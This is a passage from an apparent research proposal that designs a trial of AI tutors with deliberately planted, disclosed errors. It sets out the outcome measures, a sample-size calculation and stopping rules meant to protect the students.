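The trial needs several accuracy levels because the economic models predict that a middle level can be the worst, and a trial with only two levels could miss a dip or a peak. The last group tests the main alternative to planted errors. Teachers would have to check all of the answers in advance to make sure that the "fully accurate" label is true.

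All students should read the same notice before deciding whether to take part. It could say, for example, that between 0 and 30 of the tutor's 100 answers will be wrong on purpose, depending on the student's group. If each group read a different notice, the groups would differ in their expectations as well as in the tutor's accuracy. The tutor should sound equally confident throughout, and at the end of each session it should reveal and correct any errors the student missed.

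Researchers should choose at random, for each student, which topics the tutor gets wrong. They could then compare the student's results on those topics with her results on the others. If the flawed tutor makes her more alert in general but worse at the topics it got wrong, an average score would hide both effects.

### What to measure

**The main outcome should be how well students perform without the AI.** *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high school students in which access to a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without it by 17%. Practice scores alone would have made the tutor look successful. The final test should use new questions and take place at least a week, and preferably a month, after the last session.

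Such delays are possible but easy to skip. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists many trials that tested people without AI afterwards, but of those shown, it notes a further test a week later for only one, a trial of 69 people learning to code. The researchers should also book a spare test date, since Nagashima and colleagues lost many of their final tests when classes were cancelled.

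The **catch rate** is harder to compare between groups, because students with a fully accurate tutor have no errors to catch. So after the tutoring, every group should judge the same 20 answers from an unfamiliar AI, including some with errors the AI made on its own. The researchers should count both how many wrong answers students catch and how many right ones they reject. During the tutoring, they could ask students to mark each answer right or wrong instead of relying on a button for reporting errors.

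To measure **retained false beliefs**, the designer should include questions about the planted errors in the delayed test. Some students would give the same wrong answer without having seen the error, so the designer should compare the results with those of students whose tutor got that topic right. Vicente and Matute used a similar comparison in their dot experiments.

To measure **continued use**, the researchers could leave the tutor available for a month after the lessons end and record who opens it and which other AIs students use. They could also adapt the auction from Anthis and colleagues by letting students bid for the tutor's help on a test with a small prize.

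### How many students it would take

Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. The number of students they need in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 250

Five groups would need 1,250 students, or about 1,560 if a fifth drop out. A trial of that size is large but realistic, since *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle school students in Hamilton County Schools, who took a further test a week later.

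The researchers could use fewer students by testing them at the start and adjusting for their scores, as *StudentBench* did. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, this roughly halves the number needed. Comparing several groups with the fully accurate one raises the number again, unless the researchers choose one main comparison in advance. Comparing the 85% tutor with the fully accurate one would be a sensible choice, because the 85% tutor makes enough errors to matter and students would still have good reason to use it.

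Designers should randomly assign individual students rather than whole classes. If classes have 25 students and a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes, assigning whole classes would raise the number of students needed in each group from 250 to about 850. Students in the same class might warn each other about errors, but giving them errors on different topics would limit this.

A trial of this size couldn't find the best accuracy. Detecting a two-point difference, perhaps the most one could expect between tutors that are 85% and 90% accurate, would take about 1,570 students per group. Finding no difference wouldn't prove the errors were useless either, because with 250 students per group and no adjustment for starting scores, the margin of error is about 3.5 points.

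### When to stop

Because the trial would expose students to deliberate errors, the researchers should decide in advance what would make them stop it. They could begin with a small pilot and remove any error that fewer than half of the students catch, or that many still believe a week after its correction.

During the main trial, a student who misses several errors in a row should move to the fully accurate tutor. The researchers should still count her in her original group, since otherwise the flawed tutors' results would look better by leaving out students who were harmed.

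An independent committee should look at the results once half of the students have taken the delayed test. It should stop the trial for any group that is doing worse than the fully accurate one, using a strict threshold such as *p* < 0.005, because checking the results more than once raises the risk of a false alarm. It should also stop the trial for a group if many more of its students are giving up on the subject, even if those who remain are doing well.

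The designer should stop planting errors immediately after some events, whatever the scores are. For example, a planted error might turn up in work outside the trial, such as a shared revision guide, or the software that delivers the corrections might fail. When the trial ends, the designer should give students in every group a list of the errors they saw, with the right answers explained.
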